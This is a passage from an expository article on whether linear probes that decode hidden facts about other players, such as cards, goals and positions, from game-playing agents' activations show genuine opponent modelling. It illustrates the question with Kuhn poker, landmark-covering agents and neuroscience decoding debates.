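# When decoding information about other agents shows opponent modelling: probes, controls, interventions and behaviour

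## Probes, policies and hidden information about other players

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a neural network's internal activity. In work on game-playing networks, the fact is often something about another player that the network never receives as input, such as where an opponent is heading, how skilled a teammate is, or which card a rival holds. When such a probe succeeds, the network may have inferred the hidden fact and be using it to choose its actions. This ability is called opponent modelling, or partner modelling when the players share a goal. But the probe may also succeed because the fact correlates with something the network can observe. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence beyond the probe itself.

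### Policies, activations and memory

A game-playing agent follows a policy, a rule that takes what the agent has observed and returns an action. A policy network is a neural network that implements this rule. Its input is a set of numbers describing the observation, such as what stands on each square of a grid. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer gives a score for every available action. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations. Training usually uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that actions leading to reward become more likely. This procedure does not specify what any activation should represent, so researchers need probes to find out.

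In a feed-forward network, the activations at each step depend only on the current input. A recurrent network also carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from one step to the next. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to cook soup with a partner in a simulated kitchen, the game Overcooked-AI. The hidden state $h_t$ is updated as $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. Anything the network retains about the partner's earlier behaviour must be stored in the 128 numbers that make up the hidden state. A feed-forward network, which they trained for comparison, can respond to a partner who is standing in the way, but it cannot accumulate evidence that the partner is slow.

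This distinction is not absolute, because designers can include past events in the input. In *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026), the agent for the card game Skyjo receives the last 16 public actions with each observation, so a network with no recurrent memory could still draw inferences from them. Similarly, a prompt that lists every earlier round serves as a memory for a language model.

### What a player cannot observe

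A game is partially observable when a player receives only part of its state. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) write the state, which contains everything that is true in the game, as $s$. Player $i$ receives only $o^{(i)} = Z_i(s)$, where the function $Z_i$ omits part of the state. A latent variable here is a fact about another agent that $Z_i$ omits.

The opponent's goal is one example of hidden information. In Petran and Edelkamp's game, two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Fog hides every cell beyond a set radius, and walls block the view. An agent earns 1 for each item it reaches alone and half that if both arrive together, so it benefits from knowing which item the opponent is after. It can't observe this directly, even when it can see the opponent.

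A second example is the location of an opponent that is out of sight. *Learning Models of Adversarial Agent Behavior under Partial Observability* (2023) studies a team of trackers who have a limited field of view and only occasionally see the adversary they are following.

The third and cleanest example is a private card. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) sets out the rules of Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker. The deck holds a King, a Queen and a Jack. Two players each put a dollar into the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays out of play. If either player folds (gives up the hand), neither sees the other's card, so the agent may never learn what card its opponent held. Cards are still much easier to study than goals, because a card has a definite value from the deal onwards, whereas a goal exists only in whatever process drives the opponent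 and may change during the game.

The most a player can have about a latent variable is a belief, meaning a probability distribution over its possible values given everything observed so far. The word implies nothing about consciousness. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, define the belief as $b(s) = p(s \mid \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the history of the agent's observations and actions. Suppose a Kuhn poker player holds the Queen. The opponent has the King or the Jack, with probability one half each. Now the opponent bets. If this opponent always bets with the King and bets a third of the time with the Jack, Bayes' rule gives

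$$P(\text{King} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13} = \frac34 .$$

The same bet would leave the belief at one half if the opponent bet equally often with either card. So a belief about the card depends on an assumption about how the other player behaves.

In the decision problems that Lambrechts and colleagues study, the belief is a sufficient statistic, so an agent that has it can discard the rest of the history and still choose the best action. The agent can update its belief from the previous belief, its latest action and the newest observation, and a recurrent network's update has the same form. The researchers trained recurrent networks on mazes and hill-climbing tasks and measured the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs, which is how much one reveals about the other. During training, this measure rose for variables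 that mattered to the task and fell for the rest. The tasks contained no other player, so the result gives a reason to look for beliefs about opponents in hidden states but is not evidence that they are there.

### Building a linear probe

The recipe is short. Researchers run the finished network through many games, with its weights frozen, and record the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and moment. Next to each recording they write the true value $z$ of the latent variable, which the game software holds even though the agent never received it. Then they fit a logistic regression. For a variable with $K$ possible values, the probe computes

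$$P(z = k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)} ,$$

where $w_k$ is a vector with one weight per activation and $b_k$ is a constant. Fitting means choosing the $w$ and $b$ that give high probability to the true values. With two classes the result is a flat boundary through the space of activations, Kings on one side and Jacks on the other. (For a continuous quantity, linear regression takes the place of logistic regression.) Finally, the researchers measure accuracy on games that played no part in the fitting.

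A probe needs to be tested on data it was not trained on. *CORA* (2026) provides a small example, though its probe decodes information about an object and not another player. The agent had to remember whether it was looking for a ball or a key. The data were final hidden states from 1,000 environments, 516 with a ball and 484 with a key. A single linear layer was trained on 80% of them and tested on the remaining 200. One of the networks had a hidden state of 512 numbers, and a linear classifier with 512 inputs can almost always separate 800 scattered points perfectly, even when the labels are random. High accuracy on the 800 training cases would therefore not show that the hidden state encoded which object the agent was looking for.

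Studies differ in what they hold out from the probe's training data. Mon-Williams and colleagues probe for a partner's speed at two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. They average the hidden states from the start of an episode up to time $t$, and fit a separate probe for each subtask and each $t$. Every combination of partner speeds appears in 20 episodes with different random seeds, 16 for training and 4 for testing. The probes are therefore tested on new episodes, but with the same kinds of partner as in training. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probe language models for opponents' strategies, private cards and secret roles. They record activations at the last token (word fragment) of the prompt, just before the model names its action, because they reason that information has to be present there to affect the choice. They use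 three separate sets of games to fit the probe, choose its settings and test it.

The labels can also be a weak point. Cards are easy to label because the software dealt them, but goals are harder. Petran and Edelkamp, who train a goal predictor directly instead of probing for one, label each game after it ends. They work backwards through the record and mark every step with the food item the opponent reached next, or with its final position if it reached none. If an opponent sets out for one item but diverts to another, the whole trip is labelled with the second. A probe trained on such labels would predict where the opponent ended up, which is usually, but not always, where it meant to go.

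Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score can only be judged against a baseline. The chance baseline is the accuracy of guessing uniformly at random, $1/K$ for $K$ classes. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always naming the most common value. In the ball-and-key example these are 50% and about 52%, and with only 200 test cases, chance typically moves a score by three or four points. The two baselines can differ widely when one class is much more common than the others. If an opponent heads for the nearest food in nine games out of ten, always answering "the nearest" scores 90%, so a score of 87.8% is no evidence that the probe has decoded anything about the opponent. Mon-Williams and colleagues compare their probe with one that receives random numbers in place of hidden states. At the start of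 an episode, before the partner has done anything, the real probe does no better than this one, as expected.

These baselines are easy to beat. In Kuhn poker the opponent's card is equally likely to be any of the three, so both baselines are one third. But the agent's input includes its own card, which the opponent can't hold. A probe that picks up only the agent's own card from the activations will therefore guess the opponent's card correctly half the time. It beats both baselines even though the network has inferred nothing from how the opponent plays. Stricter controls include retraining the probe on randomly assigned labels.

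### Three routes to the same move

The term "opponent modelling" stuck because much of the early work concerned competitive games like chess. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general style. On this definition a model need not guide play; a tutoring program might model a chess player only to point out weaknesses. The claim at issue in probing studies is stronger, namely that an agent infers a latent variable about the other player and uses that inference to choose its actions.

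There are two simpler ways to play well. One is a reactive policy, which chooses actions from the current observation without inferring anything about the other agent. In Albrecht and Stone's notation, its action probabilities satisfy $P(a \mid H) = P(a \mid o^t)$, so the history $H$ affects them only through the latest observation $o^t$. A recurrent network has memory but can still learn a reactive policy, because it need not store anything about opponents.

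Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, follow the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem when other solutions were possible. Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Practised partners read more into a hint than its literal content. In one set of human games, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. Fukushima and Puphal attribute this gap to conventions, but acknowledge that a partner who simply hints at playable cards would also produce one. Agents that train together form conventions easily, and these conventions fail when the partner changes. This is one reason *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) treats play among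 agents that trained together and play in ad-hoc teams as separate tests.

Inferring something about another player, following a reactive policy and following a convention can all produce the same behaviour. Suppose two right-handed partners are playing doubles tennis, the ball comes down the middle, and the player on the right leaves it. She may have noticed over the first set that her partner likes to attack these balls, and so expects him to go for this one. In that case she has inferred something about him and is acting on it. Or she may just have seen him start towards the ball and got out of the way, as she would for anybody, which is a reactive policy. Or the pair may follow the common convention that whoever has the forehand takes the middle, which works without either of them forming any view of the other.

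If a network took her place, a probe trained to predict whether the partner will take the ball could succeed in all three cases. Under the reactive policy the partner's first step reveals the answer, and under the convention the ball's path does. Sobotka and colleagues call what their probes recover "internal beliefs", but they state that the term does not presuppose that the model uses them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between information that is present and information that a network relies on.

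Researchers need more than a successful probe before they can say that the agent models the other player. Further evidence could come from controls on the probe, comparing agents that need the information with agents that do not, removing the information from the activations, inserting a false belief, or testing behaviour in situations where modelling and reacting lead to different moves.

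## Why a successful probe does not show that an agent uses what it reveals

Once training has fixed its weights, a network is a function. The same history of observations and past actions $\eta$ always produces the same activations, $h = f(\eta)$, so anything that $h$ reveals about an opponent's hidden card was already there in $\eta$. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality. If $I(z;h)$ is the mutual information between the latent variable $z$ and the activations, then

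$$I(z;h) \le I(z;\eta).$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, a language model that researchers had often probed for grammar. They assume that no two sentences produce identical activations, which is almost certainly true. The activations then determine the sentence, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. A perfect probe on BERT would therefore measure how much a sentence reveals about its grammar, which is a fact about language rather than BERT. By the same reasoning, a perfect probe on a poker network measures how much the betting reveals about the cards.

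Real probes are not perfect, so they do measure something about the network, namely how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues left that notion undefined, but Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They restrict the observer to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and write

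$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average prediction error (measured as log loss) that any member of the family can achieve with $X$ as input, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest without it. Their example is a set of intercepted messages that contain an opponent's plans but are encrypted, so a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Decryption makes the plans usable without adding information in the ordinary sense, and the layers of a network can do something similar for a simple probe. As *Data Checklist* (2024) notes, this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

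Probe accuracy measures how accessible a variable is to one kind of predictor. High accuracy doesn't establish that the network acquired the information for a purpose, or that any later computation uses it.

### A lookup table with a perfect probe score

Kuhn poker is small enough to show this exactly. Suppose the agent holds the Queen and acts second. Each player has put one chip into the pot and can bet one more. As before, the opponent always bets with the King and bets one time in three with the Jack, so a bet means a King with probability 3/4. Overall it bets two times in three. If it checks (declines to bet), it must have the Jack. The best any probe can do is to answer "King" after a bet and "Jack" after a check, which is right with probability

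$$\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac34 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac56 .$$

Without the betting, the best guess would be right half the time.

An agent could be just a table with two rows: if the opponent checks, it checks, and if the opponent bets, it calls (matches the bet) one time in three and otherwise folds. It stores only whether the opponent bet. A probe that reads this bit scores 5/6, the highest score possible. The probe would score the same on an agent that computed its belief with Bayes' rule and stored the result, because against one fixed opponent the belief takes only two values, one for a bet and one for a check. Any state that distinguishes a bet from a check therefore also determines the belief.

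Average winnings against this opponent don't distinguish the two agents either. Calling loses two chips with probability 3/4 and wins two with probability 1/4, for an average of −1. Folding always loses the one chip already in the pot, so every mixture of calling and folding also averages −1.

The difference appears when the opponent changes. The opponents below all bet every King and differ only in how often they bluff with the Jack. The probe is unchanged and predicts "King" after a bet and "Jack" after a check.

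| Bets with the Jack | Chance of a King after a bet | Probe accuracy | Best reply to a bet | Table's loss per bet faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One time in three | 3/4 | 5/6 | Call or fold | 0 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | Fold | 1/3 chip |
| Always | 1/2 | 1/2 | Call | 2/3 chip |

Against the opponent that never bluffs, a call loses two chips and a fold loses one, so an agent that calls a third of the time loses 1/3 chip more per bet than one that always folds. Against the opponent that always bets, calling breaks even and folding loses one chip, so an agent that folds two thirds of the time loses 2/3 chip more per bet than one that always calls. The probe becomes perfectly accurate against the opponent that never bluffs, even though the agent is now losing chips it could have kept.

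### How a probe can succeed without opponent modelling

In the poker example, the probe succeeds because the hidden card correlates with something visible, the bet. In games with movement, the visible correlate is often position. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. They used linear probes to predict, from one agent's activations, which landmark each of the others would end up at. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, against 33% for chance. The network has no memory, and its input contains the other agents' positions but not their velocities, so anything the probe recovers about a partner's destination comes from where everyone is standing at a single moment.

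A probe can also infer a partner's target from the agent's own plan. If the team always divides the landmarks perfectly, an agent heading for the first one leaves the second and third for its partners. A probe that decodes only this plan will name a given partner's target correctly half the time instead of a third. The plan is less informative if the team sometimes fails to divide the landmarks. Half is the bottom of the range that Matiisen and colleagues report, and their probes generally recovered an agent's own destination more accurately than its partners', so the plan was decodable. The plan alone can't explain 70% accuracy, but the partners' positions might explain the rest.

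Fixed habits make the probe's task even easier. Agents trained with the original method developed favourite landmarks, and in one run an agent took the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three. A probe can predict that agent's target by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues noticed this and reported their main results for agents trained with a shuffled order of players, which prevented such habits.

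A probe can also succeed because the players share weights. Designers often train one network to control every player, as Matiisen and colleagues did in one variant. Suppose two copies of a network can see the same two food items, and each computes that the left one is worth more. A probe on the first copy can predict that the second will go left by reading the first copy's own valuation of the food, because both copies run the same calculation. One could call this a crude simulation of the other player, but only if the network uses the result as a prediction about that player. Pairing the agent with a partner that values the food differently would help to show whether it does.

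Sometimes the probe itself infers the latent variable. Suppose a network merely stores an opponent's last eight moves, and the latent variable is how often the opponent plays action A. A linear probe can count the A's itself. Sobotka and colleagues compared their probes with an observation baseline, which consisted of linear predictors trained directly on the game record. The baseline came close to the probe for the opponent's mix of actions, as expected, since the mix is nearly a simple count. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type, which is a nonlinear function of the record, so the language model had done part of that inference.

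More powerful probes can do more of the inference themselves. Pimentel and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, and recommend the most accurate probe available because it gives the best estimate of the total information. Their advice is sensible for that purpose but wrong for finding out what the network itself has computed.

Finally, a network may encode something that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses. For one architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had varied in tense. Much of the information came from the networks'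 starting word vectors, which had been trained on an earlier task. With random starting vectors, accuracy for the same architecture fell from about 82% to 61%. This matters for language models that play games, because they have learned a great deal about bluffing and bargaining from text before they play. In a further experiment with artificial data, networks encoded a property well above chance even when it varied at random with respect to the task.

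### When a linear probe misses information that the agent uses

A probe can also miss information that an agent could use. Suppose an opponent goes left when exactly one of two doors is open and right otherwise, and a network has one unit recording the state of each door. If all four combinations are equally common, a logistic regression on these two units gives a probability of one half every time. But one more nonlinear layer is enough to compute the opponent's direction from the same units, and an agent with such a layer could act on the result.

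A probe may also be applied to the wrong layer. Matiisen and colleagues decoded the partners' targets less accurately from the second hidden layer than from the first, and they suggest that the second layer is more involved in choosing the action. A network could use a partner's likely target in an early layer and pass forward only the resulting decision, so a probe on a later layer would miss a variable that the network had used.

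Decoding can miss information that is present in the brain. Dubois and colleagues studied regions of the macaque brain that respond to faces. Single-neuron recordings show that some of these regions strongly encode whose face the monkey is looking at, but a decoder working from brain scans could not recover the face's identity. A failed probe is therefore evidence that information is not present in a particular format at a particular place, but only weak evidence that the agent does not use that information.

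### Five claims about what an agent does with information

It helps to separate five claims that a successful probe might be taken to support. They ask progressively more of the agent.

1. **Presence.** The activations carry some information about the latent variable: $I(z;h) > 0$.
2. **Explicitness.** A simple predictor recovers the variable better from the activations than from the input: $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to z) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(\eta \to z)$.
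3. **Effect on action.** Changing the part of the activations that encodes the variable changes the action probabilities $\pi(a \mid h)$.
4. **Best response.** The action changes in the way that the payoffs require. Given a belief $b$, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected payoff $\sum_z b(z)\,u(a,z)$, where $u(a,z)$ is what the action earns if the variable has the value $z$.
5. **Transfer.** The agent still responds this way to opponents it never met in training.

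A successful probe shows only that information about the other agent is present in the activations. To test whether the network makes that information more explicit than it already is in the observations, researchers need to compare the result with a probe trained on the observations themselves. To test whether the information affects the agent's actions, they need to intervene on the activations, and to test whether the result transfers, they need new opponents.

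A later claim can be true of an agent when an earlier one is false, as the poker table shows. The agent's stored bit contains information about the card, but that information is no more explicit there than in the input, which contains the same bit. The bit does affect action, because flipping it makes the agent use the other row of the table. The agent even plays a best response to its original opponent, though only because calling and folding are equally good, and it fails on transfer. A researcher who found the bit with a probe, flipped it and saw the agent's move change might well conclude that the agent was acting on a belief about the card.

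The evidence for explicitness is better for the landmark agents. Matiisen and colleagues decoded the partners' targets more accurately from the first hidden layer than from the raw input. But they did not compare the trained layer with an untrained one, and Belinkov notes that probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. Which landmark is nearest to a partner is a nonlinear function of the coordinates, so any nonlinear layer, even an untrained one, might make it somewhat easier for a linear probe to find.

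An agent can represent information about its opponents explicitly without using it well. The language models studied by Sobotka and colleagues encode some facts about opponents in a more accessible form than the prompt does, but these internal beliefs only weakly influence what the models do.

### Is what we can decode what the system represents?

Neuroscientists faced this problem before people began probing game-playing agents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, which treats successful decoding as strong evidence about what a pattern of brain activity represents. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, so information that nothing uses is not a representation.

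The best case for the dictum, as Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct it, is that linear classifiers take a weighted sum of their inputs, and neurons are thought to read signals from other neurons in a similar way. So if a classifier can extract some information, the rest of the brain should be able to extract it too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does.

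Their most telling example concerns motion perception. The visual area V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to direction. In V1, an earlier area, fewer than half do. Yet in one brain-scanning study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Judging by accuracy alone, one would wrongly conclude that V1 represents motion more strongly than V5/MT+. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes a related point with a simulation that recovers the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. When two schemes map onto each other systematically, decoding can't show which one the system uses. Similarly, a probe for an opponent's goal might succeed on a network that represents only the direction in which the opponent is moving.

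Part of this argument doesn't carry over to artificial networks. A brain scan averages over patches of tissue more than two millimetres across, which is coarser than the columns of cells that encode line orientation in V1. Classifiers may therefore be picking up quirks of the measurement. A probe on a network reads the same numbers that the next layer receives. That layer begins by taking weighted sums, as a linear probe does, so the resemblance between classifier and later processing that Ritchie and colleagues doubt in brains holds by construction in networks. If a linear probe can read a variable, the next layer could read it in one step.

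But the next layer might not use it. Suppose the last layer computes action scores from the activations $h$ as $s = Wh + c$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $c$ is a vector of constants. Moving the activations by a vector $v$ changes the scores by $Wv$, which is zero for some directions. In the landmark agents, the last hidden layer has 128 numbers and the output has five, so there are at least 123 independent directions in which the activations can move without changing the output. If games with a King and games with a Jack differed only along such a direction, a probe could separate them perfectly, yet the agent would play them identically. (In a recurrent network, a direction that has no effect now might still affect a later move.) The conclusion of Ritchie and colleagues therefore still holds, though for the narrower reason that a network can use linearly decodable information but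 may not do so.

Their paper also considers whether a link with behaviour would justify the dictum. In one study, researchers could decode the category of a shape from two visual regions, but decoding worked better when the person answered correctly in only one of them. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as weak evidence that the person relied on that region. They object, however, that information in a region can correlate with what drives behaviour without driving it. They would prefer evidence that the structure of the activity predicts behaviour through a psychological model. For instance, people respond faster when their brain activity lies further from a classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

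The nearest equivalent in poker would be an agent that calls less often the further its activations lie on the King side of the probe's boundary. That would be stronger evidence than accuracy alone, but it would still be a correlation. Researchers can edit a network's activations directly, so they need such indirect evidence less than neuroscientists do.

### What would count as using a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling something inside a language model a belief. The paper is mainly about whether a model represents a statement as true, but most of it also applies to beliefs about opponents. *Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. *Coherence* requires them to fit together logically and stay consistent when statements are reworded.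 *Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. *Use* requires the model to tend to rely on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output.

Accuracy alone had already proved misleading. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell whether a language model took a statement to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested this method in earlier work, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Instead of truth itself, the probes had detected something that correlated with it in the original sentences.

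To test whether a model uses a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing the representation and checking whether the output changes sensibly. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend something else. They admit that such tests are hard to interpret in general, because nobody knows the overall procedure a language model uses to produce text. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one could hold the same true belief and give opposite answers.

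Games remove much of this difficulty because the rules specify the payoffs. If the agent with the Queen believes that its opponent has the King with probability $p$, calling a bet has an expected payoff of $2(1-p) - 2p = 2 - 4p$, and folding has a payoff of −1. Calling is therefore better only when $p$ is below 3/4. If a researcher raises the agent's belief from 0.6 to 0.9, the agent should switch from calling to folding, as long as it is trying to win chips.

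The other requirements need some adjustment. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to reasonableness because it is hard to say what a language model ought to believe after reading much of the internet. In Kuhn poker, however, once the opponent's strategy is known, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability a reasonable player should assign to each card the opponent might hold. Even an ideal player would guess the card wrong one time in six. The output of a probe for beliefs should therefore be compared with these probabilities as well as with the actual card.

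They also expect a model's performance to improve when its beliefs become more accurate and to worsen when someone corrupts them. In a game, this may not happen. Against the opponent that bluffs one time in three, calling and folding both lose one chip on average. A researcher could push the agent's belief up or down after every bet, turn all its calls into folds, and see no change in its average winnings. Researchers testing whether an agent uses a belief should therefore check its actions before its score.

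Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion that a representation must be capable of being wrong. They consider it redundant for their purposes, but it is useful here. When the opponent bluffs with the Jack, the poker table's bit correctly records the bet, and only the probe's translation of that bit into "King" is wrong. This is a good reason to say that the table represents the bet and not the card.

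### When decodability is evidence of use

A defender of probing can fairly reply that training rewards agents for winning, so if a task demands a variable and a successful agent's activations contain it, the simplest explanation is that the agent uses it. This argument is weaker the more likely the probe was to succeed even if the agent did not use the variable. In the tense experiment, the probe did almost equally well whether or not tense could help with the task, so its success is almost no evidence of use.

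Lambrechts and colleagues provide a more favourable case. In one of their mazes, the agent learns at the start which way the treasure lies, walks down a long corridor and must then turn the right way. With a corridor of length 50, no network achieved the maximum score with less than 5 bits of mutual information between its hidden states and the correct beliefs, out of a possible 6.67. Some of that information appears to be necessary for playing well. But the researchers also added irrelevant variables that drifted at random. With four of these, the hidden states still carried more information about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones after training. Training had reduced the information about the irrelevant variables, but there was much more to know about them. A large amount of decodable information is therefore a poor sign of relevance, and a rise during training is a better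 one.

Studies of language models give mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes can extract. Belinkov's review cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that the easier a property was to extract, the more consistent a model's predictions were with it. The review also cites Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties that probes could read well and found that performance did not necessarily fall much.

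The defender's reply is strongest when the agent can't see the variable when it chooses and no fixed habit would work instead. An agent that always turns the correct way at the end of the corridor must have remembered what it learned at the start. There the behaviour establishes that the agent uses the information, and the probe helps to locate it. In Kuhn poker against a single unchanging opponent, the agent doesn't need such a memory, since a two-row table is enough. Suppose instead that the agent played many hands against each of a varied set of opponents, and folded to those that never bluff but called those that always do. A bet looks the same from either kind of opponent, so the agent would have to tell them apart by their earlier play. If a probe then found each opponent's bluffing rate in the agent's hidden state, that would be substantial evidence of opponent modelling.

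## Studies that decode other agents' goals, positions and cards

The best-documented studies that rely mainly on decoding did not use such a design. In most of them, the agent could see the information that the probe decoded, or could infer it from a single observation of the game. Some of the studies have stronger controls than others. Two date from 2018, and the work on cards and driving is from 2025 and 2026.

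### Destinations in a cooperative task

Matiisen and colleagues tested how early in an episode one agent's activations can be used to predict where the others will end up. They recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each and trained a separate linear probe for each step to predict which landmark a partner covered at the final step. Probes on the first hidden layer beat chance from the first step and improved as the episode went on, with accuracies between 50% and 70%. In the journal version (2022), they used cross-validation, kept only episodes in which each partner covered just one landmark, and reported accuracies of 55–80%.

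At the first step, the partners have not yet done anything that could reveal their goals. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the probe may succeed there by predicting that each agent goes to its closest landmark. They also describe the task as fully observable. A partner therefore calculates its destination from almost the same information as the agent has, which makes the destination quite different from a hidden card.

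Probes on the raw observations scored close to chance (33%), because a linear classifier can't compute which landmark is closest. Probes on the network's output also scored close to chance. That is weak evidence that the agent doesn't use this information, because the landmarks move between episodes and their numbering is arbitrary. An agent may accelerate to the left in response to a partner's destination, but that action doesn't reveal whether the destination is landmark 1 or landmark 2.

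Even at the last step, the probes on the hidden layers did not reach 100%. Matiisen and colleagues attribute this to the agent only needing to know whether its own intended landmark will be free, not which partner will take which of the others. If so, their probes tested for more detail than the task requires. A probe for whether any other agent will take the intended landmark would be closer to what the agent has to act on.

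In the published reviews, one referee called it "a very big claim" that hidden layers provide clear information about other agents' intentions, and asked for cross-validation, statistical analysis or more complex scenarios. The referee also objected to calling a landmark an intention. Matiisen and colleagues responded by adding cross-validation and significance tests against 33%, and by defining an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark. The new tests make it very unlikely that the result is due to chance, but a network that had learned only the closest-landmark rule would pass them too. The tests also showed a small problem with the baseline, because probes on observations and actions differed slightly from 33%. Matiisen and colleagues attribute this difference to landmark preferences that remained in the agents.

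The other referee asked how a network could tell a real intention from a faked one. Matiisen and colleagues answered that partners in a cooperative task have no incentive to deceive, and left the question to future work. A study of a competitive game has to address it, because an opponent that walks towards one food item to draw the agent away from another would fool any rule based on distance alone.

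The landmark study therefore establishes presence. It supports explicitness only provisionally, because it lacks a comparison with an untrained layer. Matiisen and colleagues did not edit the activations, so the study does not show whether the decoded destinations affect the agents' actions.

### Partners that always take the same landmark

The original training method, MADDPG, lists the other agents in a fixed order in each agent's observation. Agent 1 always finds agent 3's position in the same slot, so it can learn agent 3's habits. In the run that Matiisen and colleagues report in detail, agent 3 chose its favourite goal 99% of the time, so a constant guess could predict its choice, while agents 1 and 2 each chose their own favourite about three times in four. Matiisen and colleagues also trained agents with the order shuffled in every episode, so that no slot belonged to a particular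 partner. Their main decoding results come from these agents.

To test how agents cope with unfamiliar partners, they also paired one trained agent with two scripted agents that each go straight to a fixed landmark, whatever happens. The trained agent succeeds only if it takes the remaining landmark. In the same detailed run, the unshuffled agents did this in 65–78% of episodes when the free landmark was their favourite, but each of the three had at least one landmark for which success fell to 2% or 3%. With their usual partners, the team succeeded in 48% of episodes.

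It would be easy to put the two findings together and conclude that the agents encoded their partners' destinations but could not respond to them. That would be a mistake, because the findings come from different agents. The failure belongs to the unshuffled agents and the headline decoding result to the shuffled ones, which coped with the scripted partners about as well as with their usual ones. The journal version gives the average success rates, with standard deviations for the scripted partners:

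| Training method | With usual partners | With scripted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 31.0% (± 29.9) |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% (± 5.5) |
| One shared network | 32.8% | 38.0% (± 5.3) |
| Several alternative policies per agent | 60.8% | 29.5% (± 32.4) |

The deviations in the first and last rows are large because these agents do very well when their favourite landmark is free and very badly when it isn't. Probes also predicted the unshuffled agents' destinations unusually well. An agent that has learned to rely on a partner's fixed habit doesn't need to model the partner, and here the agents with the most decodable partners adapted worst to new ones.

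The shuffled agents' success with scripted partners is a form of transfer, but it doesn't require them to predict anyone's destination. The scripted partners head straight for their landmarks, so an agent could find the free one by avoiding any landmark that another agent is closer to. The shuffled agents' collisions also rose about tenfold, from 0.49 to 4.93 on the study's measure. This suggests that they adapted incompletely, although the rise may be largely because the scripted partners don't swerve.

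### Flags, teammates and opponents

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) probed agents that played Capture the Flag, a much more complicated game. Two teams move through a three-dimensional map, and each tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base. The agents trained in teams of two on randomly generated maps. They saw only the pixels of their own first-person view and, unlike the landmark agents, had a recurrent memory.

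Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent has "knowledge" of a feature of the game if a logistic regression on its recurrent state predicts that feature accurately. This definition requires only that the information be present in the state. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions and asked each at five time offsets, from the recent past to the near future, which gave 200 features. They fitted the probes on 4.5 million game situations and tested them on separate episodes.

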